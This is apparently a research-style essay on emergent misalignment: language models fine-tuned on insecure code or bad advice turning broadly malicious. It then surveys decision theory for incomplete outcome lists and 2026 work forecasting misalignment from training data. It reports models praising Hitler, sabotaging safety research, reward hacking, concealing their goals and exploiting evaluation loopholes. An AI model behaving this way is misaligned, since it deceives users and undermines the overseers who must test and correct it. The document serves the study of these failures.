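Before publication, the researchers collected some evidence of how surprising their results were, so the claim of surprise doesn't rest only on hindsight. The most direct account is Evans's announcement of the paper, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *On Emergent Misalignment*. AI safety researchers who didn't know the findings read a long list of possible experimental results, which mixed the real ones with other plausible ones, and judged how surprising each would be. They found the real results highly surprising, especially the references to Hitler and the hostility to humans.

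This survey is better evidence than most claims of surprise because the respondents didn't know the result when they answered, but it is still fairly weak. Evans's announcement doesn't give the number of respondents or their ratings, and he later called it "a little survey". "Highly surprising" could also mean a probability of 10 percent or of one in 10,000.

The larger difficulty is that the survey gave researchers a list of outcomes and asked how surprising each would be. A researcher who reads "the model praises Hitler" and calls it very surprising has now considered that outcome and judged it unlikely, but the rating doesn't show whether the researcher would have thought of it without the list.

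Suppose the organisers had first asked 20 researchers an open question: what might happen to a model fine-tuned on insecure code? If 15 of them had mentioned general malice but thought it unlikely, the outcome was improbable. If none had mentioned it, the outcome was unconceived, at least by this group. Researchers might give it the same rating on the list in either case, so the organisers would need the answers to the open question to distinguish the two. Evans didn't mention such a question in the announcement.

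The difference affects what a developer does. If a company fine-tunes 200 models a year and estimates that each has a 1 percent chance of becoming broadly malicious, it should expect two such models a year, which justifies running a cheap test on all of them. A company that has never thought of the possibility won't run the test, however cautious it is about the risks it has identified.

### Whether anyone had thought of it

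Judging by how they found the effect, the researchers do not seem to have predicted it. According to Jan Betley, whom Mowshowitz quotes, they had trained the insecure-code models for an earlier project on whether models can describe their own learned behaviour. When asked whether they were aligned with human values, the models gave themselves much lower scores than before, so the researchers checked whether the models really were misaligned. Evans later wrote that he would have expected a model with this training to stay helpful and harmless on ordinary requests. The Nature supplement says that, to the researchers' knowledge, nobody had predicted behaviour of this type.

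People had already described vaguer versions of this outcome. A 2023 paper had shown that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training even when the new data is harmless. According to the "Waluigi effect", an older idea from online discussion, training a model to play a good character makes the opposite character easier to bring out. Colin Fraser, another commentator, had predicted that interfering with some of a model's preferences would disturb others unpredictably. Mowshowitz gave Fraser only a little credit because such a broad prediction would have fitted many results.

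The answer depends on how finely we describe the outcome, just as the count of unseen road objects depended on whether engineers logged deer and elk separately. Many people had recognized that fine-tuning may have bad side effects, but probably nobody had predicted that training on insecure code would make a model admire Nazis. A developer could have acted on the general description by testing for side effects, but couldn't have used it to predict that training on insecure code would have worse effects than training on insecure code requested for a class.

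Nature's referees disagreed about how surprising the result was, even after seeing the data. One called the spread from insecure code to hatred of humans very surprising. Another argued in the *Peer Review File* that earlier work already explained it, because a single direction in a model's internal activity controls whether it refuses requests, and a narrow dataset could disable that direction. Betley and colleagues replied that this explains why a model might comply with a harmful request, but not why it would give a harmful answer to an innocent one. They seem to be right, given how differently their compliant models behaved from those trained on insecure code.

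The same referee suggested that the model had inferred a hidden objective, which would make this a case of goal misgeneralization. Betley and colleagues doubted that the models had goals at all. The models' bad behaviour was scattered and served no evident purpose, whereas the agent that ran past the coin consistently tried to go right. It also made little difference whether the models were told they would gain or lose points for behaving badly.

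### The broad change was easier to learn

Later experiments made the result look less strange. Turner, Soligo and colleagues built what they called model organisms, simple models that show an effect clearly enough to study. They fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or recommendations for extreme sports. The *Peer Review File* reports that up to 40 percent of the models' answers to unrelated questions were then misaligned, and more than 95 percent were coherent. The effect appeared in models from several families, including some very small ones. Researchers at OpenAI found that the internal features most responsible in affected models corresponded to toxic characters and sarcastic bad advice.

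These studies show that the effect isn't limited to code, but they don't explain why a model learns more than its training data requires. Soligo and colleagues (2026) compared two solutions that fit such data, one in which the model gives bad answers only on the training topic and one in which it is bad in general. They found that training reaches the general solution much more easily, according to the summary in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026). Zhang and colleagues tried to steer a Qwen model away from the general solution by varying how the learning rate changed during training. No schedule they tried produced a model that fitted the risky financial advice equally well and behaved clearly better elsewhere. Other changes to the training might still succeed.

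Evans's intuitive explanation is that pretraining text contains plenty of characters who are bad in many ways, but very few who are malicious only when writing Python code and otherwise kind and honest. Suppose a model initially assigns a generally malicious assistant ten times the probability of a narrowly malicious one. Both would write the same insecure code, so 6,000 examples of it leave the odds at ten to one.

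This has the same structure as Young's hidden bit. More insecure code can't settle which character the model should adopt, but examples from other subjects can. Suppose the generally malicious assistant gives a good answer on other subjects half the time, and the narrow one always does. Ten good answers then multiply the odds of the malicious character by 0.5¹⁰, or about one in 1,000, which leaves them at roughly 100 to one in favour of the narrow character.

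Real models respond less readily than this. When OpenAI's researchers mixed good and bad examples, broad misalignment appeared only once 75 percent of the code dataset was insecure, but 25 percent bad advice was enough in the medical dataset.

### Response lengths and formats

Some researchers think the evidence for emergent misalignment is more fragile than it looks. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen model on bad financial advice, then good advice, then bad advice again. The first round caused misalignment. The second appeared to remove it within about 40 examples, and the change seemed permanent because the third round had little effect.

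Rao and colleagues then noticed that the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. After they made the lengths similar, the model became misaligned again when they went back to training it on bad advice, so its apparent resistance had come largely from the difference in length. They conclude that existing demonstrations may overstate how robust the effect is, but not that it is absent. Their experiment casts more doubt on the remedy than on the original finding. A developer who trusted the first result would have believed that a few good examples protect a model against later bad ones.

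The format of the training data also matters. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) rewrote harmful advice as code, for example turning a question about blood donation into a programming task. Misalignment fell by an average of 52.5 percent across the datasets they converted between advice and code, although the content stayed the same. They argue that the spread of misalignment is ordinary generalization, strongest on questions that resemble the training data, and therefore predictable.

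Researchers also disagree about how to interpret the misbehaviour. *Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned* proposes that fine-tuning removed the assistant's restraint and let through the range of things people write. As evidence, it reports that an unmodified GPT-4o, when asked to judge whether answers came from a person or a language model, was far more likely to attribute the insecure-code model's answers to a person. The loss of restraint could explain crude and offensive answers, but it explains sabotaged safety research less naturally.

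### What one rate leaves out

Most studies still summarise the effect with the eight questions that Betley and colleagues selected. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, compared that figure with a much larger test of eight separate behaviours, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets each. For every behaviour, they measured how far its rate had moved towards the maximum:

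shift = (new rate − old rate) / (1 − old rate).

If a model deceived people on 50 percent of the prompts before fine-tuning and on 70 percent afterwards, the shift is 0.2/0.5, or 0.4. Domingues and colleagues left out prompts on the same subject as the training data, so that a model trained on bad medical advice didn't count as broadly misaligned for giving more of it.

The single rate correlated well with the average size of the change (0.84) but was a much worse guide to what had changed. Among pairs of models with identical rates, the largest difference on any one behaviour was typically 0.28, about four times what measurement error would produce. In 68 percent of those pairs, at least one behaviour differed by more than 0.20.

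Averaged over the eight models, training on insecure code produced a misalignment rate of 0.00 on the original eight questions but shifted discrimination by 0.18. A developer who relied on these standard questions would have concluded that the training had no side effects. Training on bad mathematics answers also produced a rate of 0.00 but shifted deception by 0.31.

The models differed greatly, with an average shift of 0.565 for Mistral's Ministral 3 and 0.001 for Alibaba's Qwen3.8. The first figure may partly reflect lost ability, since Ministral's scores on ordinary tests fell by almost seven points. The second may reflect the fine-tuning method, which left much of Qwen3.8's unusual network unchanged. The shift had no clear relationship with model size, whereas Betley and colleagues had found a stronger effect in larger models. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination only once,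 so they can't say how much the results would change with a different random seed.

Emergent misalignment is still a real effect, which several groups have produced with different data and models. But a developer can't assume that a result from GPT-4o will hold for another model, or that a low rate of misaligned answers on a few questions means little has changed.

### A label that arrives after the surprise

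Ontological uncertainty fits this failure better than any other so far, but by definition the category can't help predict particular failures. A developer can't assign an outcome to it in advance, because naming the outcome makes it a known possibility. By the time Betley and colleagues could have labeled "insecure code causes general malice" as ontological, they knew about it, and their remaining questions were epistemic.

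The usual reply is that the category was never meant to predict particular failures. It is meant to remind developers that their lists of possible failures are incomplete, which justifies watching for trouble of any kind and keeping some resources in reserve. This is a reasonable defence, and it can produce a forecast. If a company had tested 50 fine-tuned models on a wide range of subjects and found an unforeseen change in five, it could expect something similar in about a tenth of the next batch, provided that it trained them in much the same way. But that forecast comes from the company's test record, and would be the same if the company had labelled all five changes "epistemic" or had not categorised them at all.

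Monitoring can work without anyone knowing the cause of a failure, and some of it takes little testing. If a model gives a bad answer to 5 percent of ordinary questions, a tester who collects eight independent answers has about a 34 percent chance of seeing at least one bad answer (1 − 0.95⁸). With 59 answers, the chance is 95 percent. These figures assume that the tester asks the right sort of question and recognises a bad answer, and they don't hold for a model that misbehaves only after a trigger. Domingues and colleagues also cite evidence that some remedies hide emergent misalignment instead of removing it, so the model passes standard tests but still misbehaves in particular contexts.

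Developers have started to monitor training more closely. *Avalon-M1* (2026) cites MacDiarmid and colleagues as a reason to take reward hacking seriously. Its developers inspected their environments before training and kept checking them as increasingly capable agents looked for ways to raise their reward. They made 305 fixes across 114 collections of environments during the run. One environment let agents find the correct repair in the project's history, a loophole that agents had also found in SWE-bench. The initial inspection had not been enough, although the general danger was already well known.

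A reserve margin is harder to define for a language model than for a bridge. It might mean giving a newly trained model less access than its test results seem to justify, or requiring a person to approve its changes to important files. Either would have limited the sabotage by Anthropic's cheating model, whatever its cause. But a bridge engineer can choose a margin from records of past loads. Nobody has comparable records of how far a model's behaviour can change after fine-tuning, so the category supports having a margin but doesn't indicate how large it should be.

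Developers could therefore have classified this failure beforehand only as an unspecified side effect of fine-tuning, and that category would not have given them a measurement that revealed it. The insecure-code models did give a warning by rating their own alignment lower, which the researchers noticed because another project had led them to ask. Relying on such self-reports in general would be risky, since MacDiarmid and colleagues' model concealed its goals when users asked about them.

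The recommended remedy, to study the system and extend one's understanding of it, worked quite well after the discovery. It produced the control datasets, the explanation in terms of characters and the inoculation prompts, but it has not yet made the next result easy to predict. Jose and Stastny found that inoculation prompts worked in their setting, so they tried to instil the same idea before reinforcement learning by training a model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws. The model seemed convinced, since it defended the idea in debates and approved of its own cheating. After it had learned to cheat, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for cheating models that had not seen the documents.

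## Choosing when the list of possible outcomes is incomplete

Emergent misalignment surprised researchers partly because apparently nobody had listed it as a possible outcome. Economists and philosophers have studied incomplete lists of outcomes for about a century, usually without AI in mind. Faulkner, Feduzi and Runde (2016) collect some of the terms they have used, including "unforeseen contingencies", "unawareness", "unknowledge" and "bolts from the blue".

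Suppose a town takes its water from a river, and a manager has to secure the supply for the next thirty years. She gives a probability of 0.6 to dry decades and 0.4 to wet ones. Earlier plans went wrong for reasons nobody had listed, so she suspects that this list is incomplete too, but she still has to decide what to build.

### Unknown odds

Most later writers start from the distinction between risk and uncertainty in the economist Frank Knight's *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). Under risk, we know how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar cases, as an insurer knows roughly how many houses burn down each year. Under uncertainty, we don't know this distribution, usually because the situation is too unusual to group with others.

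The main example in Knight's *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* is a manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory. The manufacturer can't calculate the odds of success the way we can with dice, and has too few similar cases to count. He can only make an estimate and have some degree of confidence in it. Knight thought it hard to imagine anyone relying on the share of past factory extensions that had succeeded. But he noticed that people often rely on the record of all the decisions one person has made. A manufacturer who has usually been right about other matters has some reason to trust this estimate too.

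Knight mostly wrote about unknown odds. He mentioned unlisted outcomes only briefly, "for completeness", as events so unexpected that they hardly count as errors of judgement. Townsend and colleagues (2024), however, think his true uncertainty was about which outcomes are possible. If so, his idea is closer to the water manager's problem than the usual summary suggests.

Forty years later, Ellsberg, in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, showed that unknown odds affect people's choices in a way that no set of probabilities can describe. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others, which are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball, and each of these bets pays $100 if it wins:

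| Bet | Chance of winning |
|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 |
| Black | Between 0 and 2/3 |
| Red or yellow | Between 1/3 and 1 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 |

Many people prefer betting on red to betting on black, but also prefer "black or yellow" to "red or yellow". The first preference implies that red is more likely than black, and the second implies the reverse, because yellow adds the same probability to both bets. These choices break the rules of rational choice that the statistician Leonard Savage set out in 1954. Ellsberg reports that several thoughtful people, including Savage, kept their preferences after reconsidering them in light of the rules.

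One explanation is that people judge each bet by its lowest possible chance of winning. Red then beats black by 1/3 to 0, and "black or yellow" beats "red or yellow" by 2/3 to 1/3. In Ellsberg's milder version, people treat the worst outcomes as somewhat more likely than their best estimates imply.

The manager could follow this advice if she distrusted her 0.6 and thought the true figure lay between 0.4 and 0.8. But everyone who bets on Ellsberg's urn knows that the ball will be red, black or yellow, so the experiment doesn't show how to choose when an unlisted outcome, such as a green ball, is possible.

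### What the engineering categories merge

Bradley and Drechsler (2013), in *Types of Uncertainty*, give the manager's worry a place in a larger scheme. They begin with Savage's way of laying out a decision, which is a table with a row for each option, a column for each state of the world and a consequence in each cell. Savage knew that this works only in what he called a small world, where a person can list every contingency and knows what each option would lead to. Outside it, the manager can be uncertain about any part of the table:

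| Kind of uncertainty | What the manager doesn't know |
|---|---|
| State | Whether the coming decades will be dry or wet |
| Option | How much a new reservoir would leak in dry decades |
| Ethical | How much a rare fish in the river matters compared with lower water bills |
| State-space | Whether "dry" and "wet" are the only possibilities that matter |

Bradley and Drechsler treat the severity of uncertainty as a separate question. Severity depends on whether a person has enough information for a precise judgement, enough for only a rough one, or none at all. An engineer would call the wind's variation aleatory and a poorly measured failure rate epistemic. In Bradley and Drechsler's scheme, both are uncertainty about the state of the world, and they differ mainly in severity.

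The epistemic category also merges the first two rows of the table, because the manager knows about both gaps. People will eventually find out whether the decades are dry, but if she never builds the reservoir, nobody will learn how much it would have leaked. Bradley and Drechsler call the uncertainty about leakage counterfactual, since it concerns what would happen if things were different. Goal misgeneralization involves the same kind of uncertainty, since the open question in CoinRun was what the agent would do if the coin were somewhere else.

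None of the three engineering categories covers uncertainty about values. In Bradley and Drechsler's example, a buyer knows every specification of a Porsche and a Ferrari but is unsure whether speed matters more than safety. The manager could count every fish in the river and still not know how much to pay to protect them. Some philosophers think such doubts are about facts, such as what a person would prefer after enough experience, or what is objectively good. Bradley and Drechsler don't choose between these views, but they point out that such facts would be very hard to establish.

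This gap in the engineering scheme matters for reward models. More comparisons can reduce uncertainty about what people choose, but they can't settle what people ought to want from a chatbot when, for example, an honest answer would hurt the person asking. A developer who treats that question as epistemic uncertainty may keep collecting comparisons when somebody needs to decide.

The fourth row roughly matches ontological uncertainty, but Bradley and Drechsler divide it into three cases. The list may be too coarse, as when "dry" doesn't distinguish dry summers from dry winters. It may omit a state of the world whose consequences are familiar, such as a burst main that causes an ordinary shortage. Or nobody may have imagined the consequence itself. They argue that a person can convert the first two cases into other kinds of uncertainty, but apparently not the third.

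Converting one kind of uncertainty into another adds to the second kind. Bradley and Drechsler compare this to sweeping dirt from under one part of a carpet to another, where it makes a bigger heap. The manager can complete her list by adding a column headed "anything else", but that column has no obvious probability and an unknown consequence in every cell.

### The entry for "anything else"

Philosophers of science call this entry the catch-all hypothesis. Gansch and Adee's "unknown" row was one, with an illustrative probability of 0.1. Even if the manager accepts a figure like that, she will have trouble updating it when evidence arrives.

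Suppose the river drops by half after a rainy month. The manager had given a probability of 0.5 to a farm upstream taking more water, 0.4 to a faulty gauge and 0.1 to anything else. She thinks that such a drop would have a 20 percent chance if the farm were responsible and a 5 percent chance if the gauge were faulty. To update her beliefs, she also needs the chance of the drop given "anything else". Call it x. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the farm is responsible is now

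(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.1x) = 0.1 / (0.12 + 0.1x).

If x is 0, the answer is 83 percent. If x is 1, it is 45 percent, and the catch-all is as likely as the farm.

The manager can't work out x because "anything else" isn't a definite explanation. It covers a landslide that would make the drop almost certain, many things that would have no effect on the river, and possibilities nobody has thought of. She would have to list all these explanations and average over them to find x, but she needs the catch-all because she can't list them.

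The philosopher Wesley Salmon suggested in 1990 that scientists should compare only the explanations they have. On that approach, the farm is five times as likely as the gauge whatever x is, because x cancels out of the ratio. The ratio is enough to decide which to investigate first, but it doesn't show whether either explanation is right, which the manager needs to know before she sues the farmer.

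Kyle Stanford's book *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) gives a reason to take the catch-all seriously. Scientists often support a theory by eliminating its rivals, which works only if the true theory is among those they considered. Stanford argues from history that it often wasn't. Darwin, for example, supposed that a parent's body sheds particles that pass on its features. According to Stanford, Darwin never seriously considered that parent and child might resemble each other because both developed from the same inherited material, though the evidence of the time supported that idea about equally well. Stanford concludes from repeated failures like this one that today's scientists are probably overlooking good alternatives too.

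Critics answer that past failures are a poor guide because there are now far more scientists, with better methods. Stanford has replied that peer review and competition for grants may make modern science less open to radical ideas. This is hard to settle from history, because we can recognise a missed alternative only after someone has found it. Either way, Stanford's argument is a reason to put something in the "anything else" column, but it doesn't show what belongs there or how probable it is.

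### Making room for a new outcome

Suppose the manager then learns of a possibility she had never considered, that a chemical leak could make the river undrinkable for years. Ordinary Bayesian updating can't add it to her list. Updating can rule possibilities out and share their probability among the rest, but it multiplies each old probability, so a possibility that started at zero stays at zero.

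Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, propose a rule for lists that grow. The old possibilities give up probability to the new one in proportion, so that the ratios between them stay the same. If the new outcome receives probability q, an old probability p becomes

(1 − q) × p.

If the chemical leak has probability q = 0.1, the probability of a dry decade falls from 0.6 to 0.54 and that of a wet decade from 0.4 to 0.36. If q = 0.5, they fall to 0.3 and 0.2. The ratio stays three to two whatever the leak's probability, but the rule doesn't determine q.

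Karni and Vierø derive the rule from assumptions about consistent choice. The most important one here is that a discovery shouldn't change how a person ranks two bets that differ only on the old possibilities. If the manager preferred a bet on dry decades to a bet on wet ones before she heard about the leak, she should still prefer it afterwards.

They also distinguish ways in which a list can grow. They define a state of the world as a complete statement of what each option would lead to. Two options with two possible consequences each give 2², or four, states. Adding a third consequence raises the number to 3², or nine, and the new states take probability from the old ones. Adding a third option instead raises it to 2³, or eight, by splitting each old state in two, and the two halves together keep the old state's probability.

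People can also discover a connection that they had thought impossible. French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, and the bowls bred mosquitoes that carried yellow fever. The doctors knew about the bowls and the disease but gave no probability to a link between them. Karni and Vierø's rule again assigns some probability to the new possibility while keeping the ratios among the old probabilities.

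They acknowledge that their theory doesn't predict the probability of a newly discovered event, but point out that standard Bayesian theory doesn't supply starting probabilities either. This defence is logically fair but less reassuring for a forecaster, because the manager could choose her starting probabilities before any evidence came in, but can choose a probability for the chemical leak only after she has thought of it.

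Keeping the old ratios may also be a mistake. *Beyond Uncertainty* (Steele and Stefánsson, 2021) argues that a discovery can also affect how likely the old possibilities are. Suppose the manager hears for the first time of an ocean current that sometimes shifts and brings decades of drought. She can split both "dry" and "wet" according to whether the current shifts. The rule would leave "dry" at 0.6 overall, but she now has good reason to raise it. A defender could say that she received both a new idea and some evidence about rainfall, and that only the evidence should change the ratio. In practice, the two usually arrive together. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) relaxed Karni's earlier theory so that a discovery can also rule out some of the old possibilities.

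### Expecting to be surprised

Steele and Stefánsson mainly discuss a puzzle about people who know they have overlooked something. People can't choose what to be unaware of, and discovering something they overlooked always surprises them, but they do seem to learn where surprises are likely. The manager would expect more surprises from a new kind of desalination plant than from a type of pipe the town has used for fifty years. She can give "anything else" more weight for the plant without guessing what might go wrong with it.

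Karni and Vierø (2014) build this kind of anticipation into a formal model. Their decision-maker has beliefs about how likely she is to discover an unknown consequence, and attaches a value to consequences that she can't describe and may not exist. In the model, her choices reveal both. If she turns down a cheap but untried technology, for instance, she may think surprises are likely or expect them to be bad. The model represents her attitude to the unknown consistently, but she can't use it to check whether that attitude is accurate.

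### Plans that work in many futures

Robust decision-making starts from the plans instead of the probabilities. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes presented it in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), a book from the research organisation RAND. They designed it for deep uncertainty, in which the people involved don't know, or can't agree on, how the world works, how likely the outcomes are or how much each outcome matters. Analysts run each plan through many simulated futures, look for the conditions in which it fails, and revise it. They want a plan that does tolerably well in most of these futures, even if it isn't the best one for the most likely future.

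The manager's choice is a very small example of this. Costs are in millions and include the damage from shortages. A plan's regret here is its cost minus the lowest cost of any plan in the same future. Regret also guided training in the maze games.

| Plan | Cost if wet | Cost if dry | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build nothing | 0 | 200 | 120 |
| Large reservoir | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Small reservoir, enlarged if needed | 30 | 110 | 30 |

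The small reservoir is not the cheapest plan in any one outcome, but it is always close to the cheapest. It has the lowest average cost if the probability of dry decades is between 25 and 62.5 percent. The manager, who puts that probability at 60 percent, and a colleague who puts it at 30 percent can therefore agree to build the small reservoir without changing their estimates.

Bayesian critics suspect that the method implicitly uses probabilities. An analyst who counts the simulated futures in which a plan fails is treating those futures as equally likely, and a different set of futures could favour a different plan. Supporters reply that they bring in probabilities at the end, as a check. The manager would ask whether she is confident that the chance of dry decades is above 62.5 percent. If she isn't, she has little reason to pay for the large reservoir.

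Regret also depends on which options are on the list. Suppose an engineer proposes a pipeline that costs 150 million to build but would earn back 130 million in dry decades, when neighbouring towns would buy the water. The lowest cost in the dry future is now 20 million, so the small reservoir's regret there rises to 90 million. The large reservoir's largest regret is still 80 million, so adding the pipeline changes the choice from the small reservoir to the large one, even though the pipeline itself is not chosen. This is awkward for someone who suspects that her lists are incomplete. She can avoid the problem by setting a fixed limit on cost, such as 120 million in any future, which the small reservoir meets with or without the pipeline, but somebody then has to justify the limit.

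A robust plan can also fail for a reason nobody simulated. Both reservoirs fill from the river, so a chemical leak could ruin either of them. Simulating ten thousand combinations of rainfall and demand wouldn't reveal this if the model left out water quality. Lempert and colleagues therefore favour plans that can change. A town that starts with the small reservoir has spent 30 million instead of 80 million, and could spend the difference on a well if the river became unusable. Bradley and Drechsler mention a similar idea from the economist David Kreps, who treats a preference for flexibility as a sign that someone anticipates unforeseen events. But flexibility helps only if the manager notices the problem while she can still act.

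### Choosing assumptions about AI

*Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (Worley, 2018) applies similar reasoning to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Worley expects the attempt to align such a system with human interests to end in either near-total success or catastrophe. Researchers who reject a method that would have worked lose time, but trusting one that fails may lead to catastrophe. Other things being equal, they should therefore prefer the first mistake.

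A plan should therefore rest on few assumptions. If each assumption independently has a 90 percent chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is 66 percent for a plan that needs four and 59 percent for a plan that needs five. When an assumption is unavoidable and impossible to check, Worley recommends choosing the one that would do least harm if it were false.

Worley applies this approach to the question of whether there are moral facts. Suppose designers assume that an AGI can discover such facts and use them to settle conflicts between people's values. If there are none, the system may treat arbitrary principles as facts and impose them. If designers instead wrongly assume that there are no moral facts, the system might still behave well, because the facts would have influenced the human values it learned. Worley concludes that leaving the question open is safest.

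Worley departs from the rule on the question of whether an AGI will have a mind. Methods that engage with a system's understanding of the world fail if it has no mind, while methods that work on its program or behaviour don't depend on the answer. The cautious assumption is therefore that it has no mind, but Worley recommends assuming that it has one, because Worley expects the other methods to fail. On this forecast, hand-written rules will become too complex, and a system trained on measured behaviour will drift away from what the measure stands for, which is the problem behind reward hacking.

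That exception is consistent with the proviso "other things being equal", but it means that Worley still had to predict which methods would succeed, even with the rule. The claim that delay does relatively little harm is also a prediction, and it could be wrong if less careful developers went ahead in the meantime.

### Where a number could come from

These accounts mainly help the manager decide how to act without a prediction. None of them would have led her to think of the chemical leak, but she can use them to keep her old odds in the same proportion to one another, avoid plans that depend on one future, and hold some money back.

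A limited forecast of unlisted events is still possible. Suppose that such events upset five of the town's last twenty water plans. The manager could then give "anything else" a probability of about 0.25 and reduce dry and wet decades to 0.45 and 0.30. Bradley and Drechsler say that a decision-maker cannot assign a probability to "anything else", which seems too strong when there is a record like this. The 0.25 comes from grouping past decisions, as Knight suggested, and like the Good-Turing estimate, it assumes that future cases will resemble past ones.

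The probability of a surprise may not by itself change what she builds. If a surprise would hurt every plan equally, even a high probability doesn't affect their ranking. The probability matters when some plans leave her better able to respond than others.

A company could keep a similar record of changes in its fine-tuned language models that weren't on its list of possible outcomes. The record would be less useful with a new training method, which is when the company would most want guidance. It also wouldn't have distinguished the effects of training on insecure code from those of training on the same code written for a security class. To predict that difference, someone would have to study the training data.

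## Forecasting misalignment from the training data

In 2026, several groups of researchers tried to predict how a dataset would affect a language model before anyone trained a model on it, then scored their forecasts against the results. Those scores provide a baseline for testing the engineering categories. If sorting uncertainty into kinds helps with prediction, forecasters who do it should score better than those who don't.

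*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest of these tests. The test contains more than 5,000 questions of the form "If developers fine-tune this model on this dataset, will this kind of misbehaviour become clearly more common?" The questions cover 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 failure modes, such as deception, resisting shutdown and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

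Ten of the datasets each contain 1,000 examples of one flaw in one subject. In one of them, a tutor pads students' work with whatever the marking scheme rewards. The researchers kept only examples that an AI safety monitor failed to flag. Six other datasets contain ordinary questions with correct answers. The last 16 come from two real training collections, and most have flawed examples mixed in.

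The researchers fine-tuned the models to see which failures emerged. Before and after training, they asked each model 200 multiple-choice questions per failure mode, 20 times each. Each question had one misaligned option. They counted a failure as having emerged if the model chose that option more often after training and the increase was both statistically significant and larger than the model's usual drift after harmless fine-tuning.

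The final test used 426 cases, each pairing one of the five most capable models with a dataset. The failure emerged in 95 of them, or about 22 percent. The forecaster had not learned from any of these models or datasets, so it faced much the same problem as a developer who wants to forecast the next model's behaviour from older models.

### Four signals and a formula

The best forecaster used four signals, all available before training:

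- The base rate is how often the failure mode emerged in earlier fine-tuning runs.
- Coherence is how consistently the dataset pushes a model toward that failure mode. An AI agent samples 100 to 200 of the examples and writes a short report, and a second AI model turns the report into a score.
- Breadth is the highest coherence score the dataset gets for any of the 16 failure modes.
- Prior tendency is how often the model already picks the misaligned option.

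Logistic regression combines the signals into a probability. It adds them up with fixed weights and then applies the same S-shaped formula that reward models use for people's preferences:

P(failure emerges) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)),

z = −1.97 + 0.96 × base rate − 0.50 × coherence + 2.40 × breadth − 0.19 × prior tendency.

Each signal is measured in standard deviations from its average. If all four are average, z is −1.97 and the forecast is 12 percent. If coherence and breadth are both one standard deviation above average, the forecast rises to 48 percent. If the base rate is also one standard deviation above average, the forecast rises to 71 percent.

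The minus sign in front of coherence is a side effect of using both coherence and breadth, which nearly duplicate each other. Breadth is the maximum of the coherence scores, and the correlation between the two signals is 0.97. The sign does not mean that pushing a model toward deception makes deception less likely. When Chen and colleagues dropped coherence and refitted the formula, the forecasts were just as good.

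### What the scores mean

The researchers scored forecasts in three ways. One was AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that the forecaster gave a higher probability to a random case in which the failure emerged than to a random case in which it didn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The four-signal forecaster scored 0.801, so it correctly ranked about four in five pairs of cases, one with the failure and one without.

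Balanced accuracy measures yes-or-no answers. The failure emerged in only 95 of the 426 cases, so always answering "no" would be right 78 percent of the time. The researchers therefore resampled the cases until the failure had emerged in half of them. On the resampled cases, always answering "no" scores 50 percent, and the forecaster scored 69.7 percent. Its warnings would be right less often than that in practice, because most cases are harmless. If it is right 69.7 percent of the time on both failures and harmless cases, it would catch about 66 of the 95 failures and raise about 100 false alarms, so only about 40 percent of its warnings would be correct.

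The Brier score measures the probabilities themselves. It is the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the failure emerged and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better. A forecast of 70 percent scores 0.09 if the failure emerges and 0.49 if it doesn't. The forecaster's average was 0.134. Always answering 50 percent scores 0.25, but that is an easy rival to beat. Always answering 22 percent scores

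0.22 × 0.78² + 0.78 × 0.22² ≈ 0.17.

A developer could have come close to this without hindsight, because failures emerged in about 25 percent of the training cases. Compared with that constant, the forecaster reduced the error by a little over a fifth, which is a real but modest gain.

| Forecaster | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Always 22 percent | 0.500 | 0.17 |
| Open model fine-tuned to forecast | 0.682 | 0.165 |
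| Base rate alone | 0.713 | 0.153 |
| Base rate and prior tendency | 0.736 | 0.148 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, given all four signals | 0.785 | 0.206 |
| Four signals in the formula | 0.801 | 0.134 |

Leading language models did poorly when the researchers showed them only 100 training examples and asked for a probability. Their AUROC ranged from 0.48 to 0.653, with Claude Opus 4.6 scoring highest. Models that forecast the effects of their own training did worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.448. With all four signals in its prompt, GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the cases almost as well as the formula, but its probabilities were so far off that always answering 22 percent would have scored better.

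### How much comes from reading the data

About half of the improvement in the Brier score comes from base rates alone, without any information about the dataset, because some failure modes emerge more often than others. But deception's base rate can't help a developer determine which of two datasets is more likely to cause deception, since it is the same for both. When Chen and colleagues compared cases only within a single failure mode, the base rate's AUROC fell to exactly 0.5. Adding the model's prior tendency raised it to 0.70, and reading the data raised it to 0.79.

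The forecaster is weaker at distinguishing between models. Three of its signals are the same for every model, and the fourth's effect was no longer statistically clear after the researchers accounted for the similarity of cases that share a dataset. So the forecaster mainly estimates how hazardous a dataset is, but models respond very differently to the same data. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, and a correlation of 0.67 between a model's size and the severity of the effect.

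Multiple-choice answers are also only a stand-in for behaviour. The researchers used their forecasts to find and delete 244 risky examples from a collection of 1,000 ordinary conversations. Four models fine-tuned on the edited collection chose misaligned options slightly less often than models fine-tuned on the full one. For GPT-4.1, though, deleting 244 examples at random worked better. When an AI auditor held simulated conversations of up to 30 turns with GPT-4.1, the difference between the versions trained on the edited and full collections was too small to distinguish from zero.

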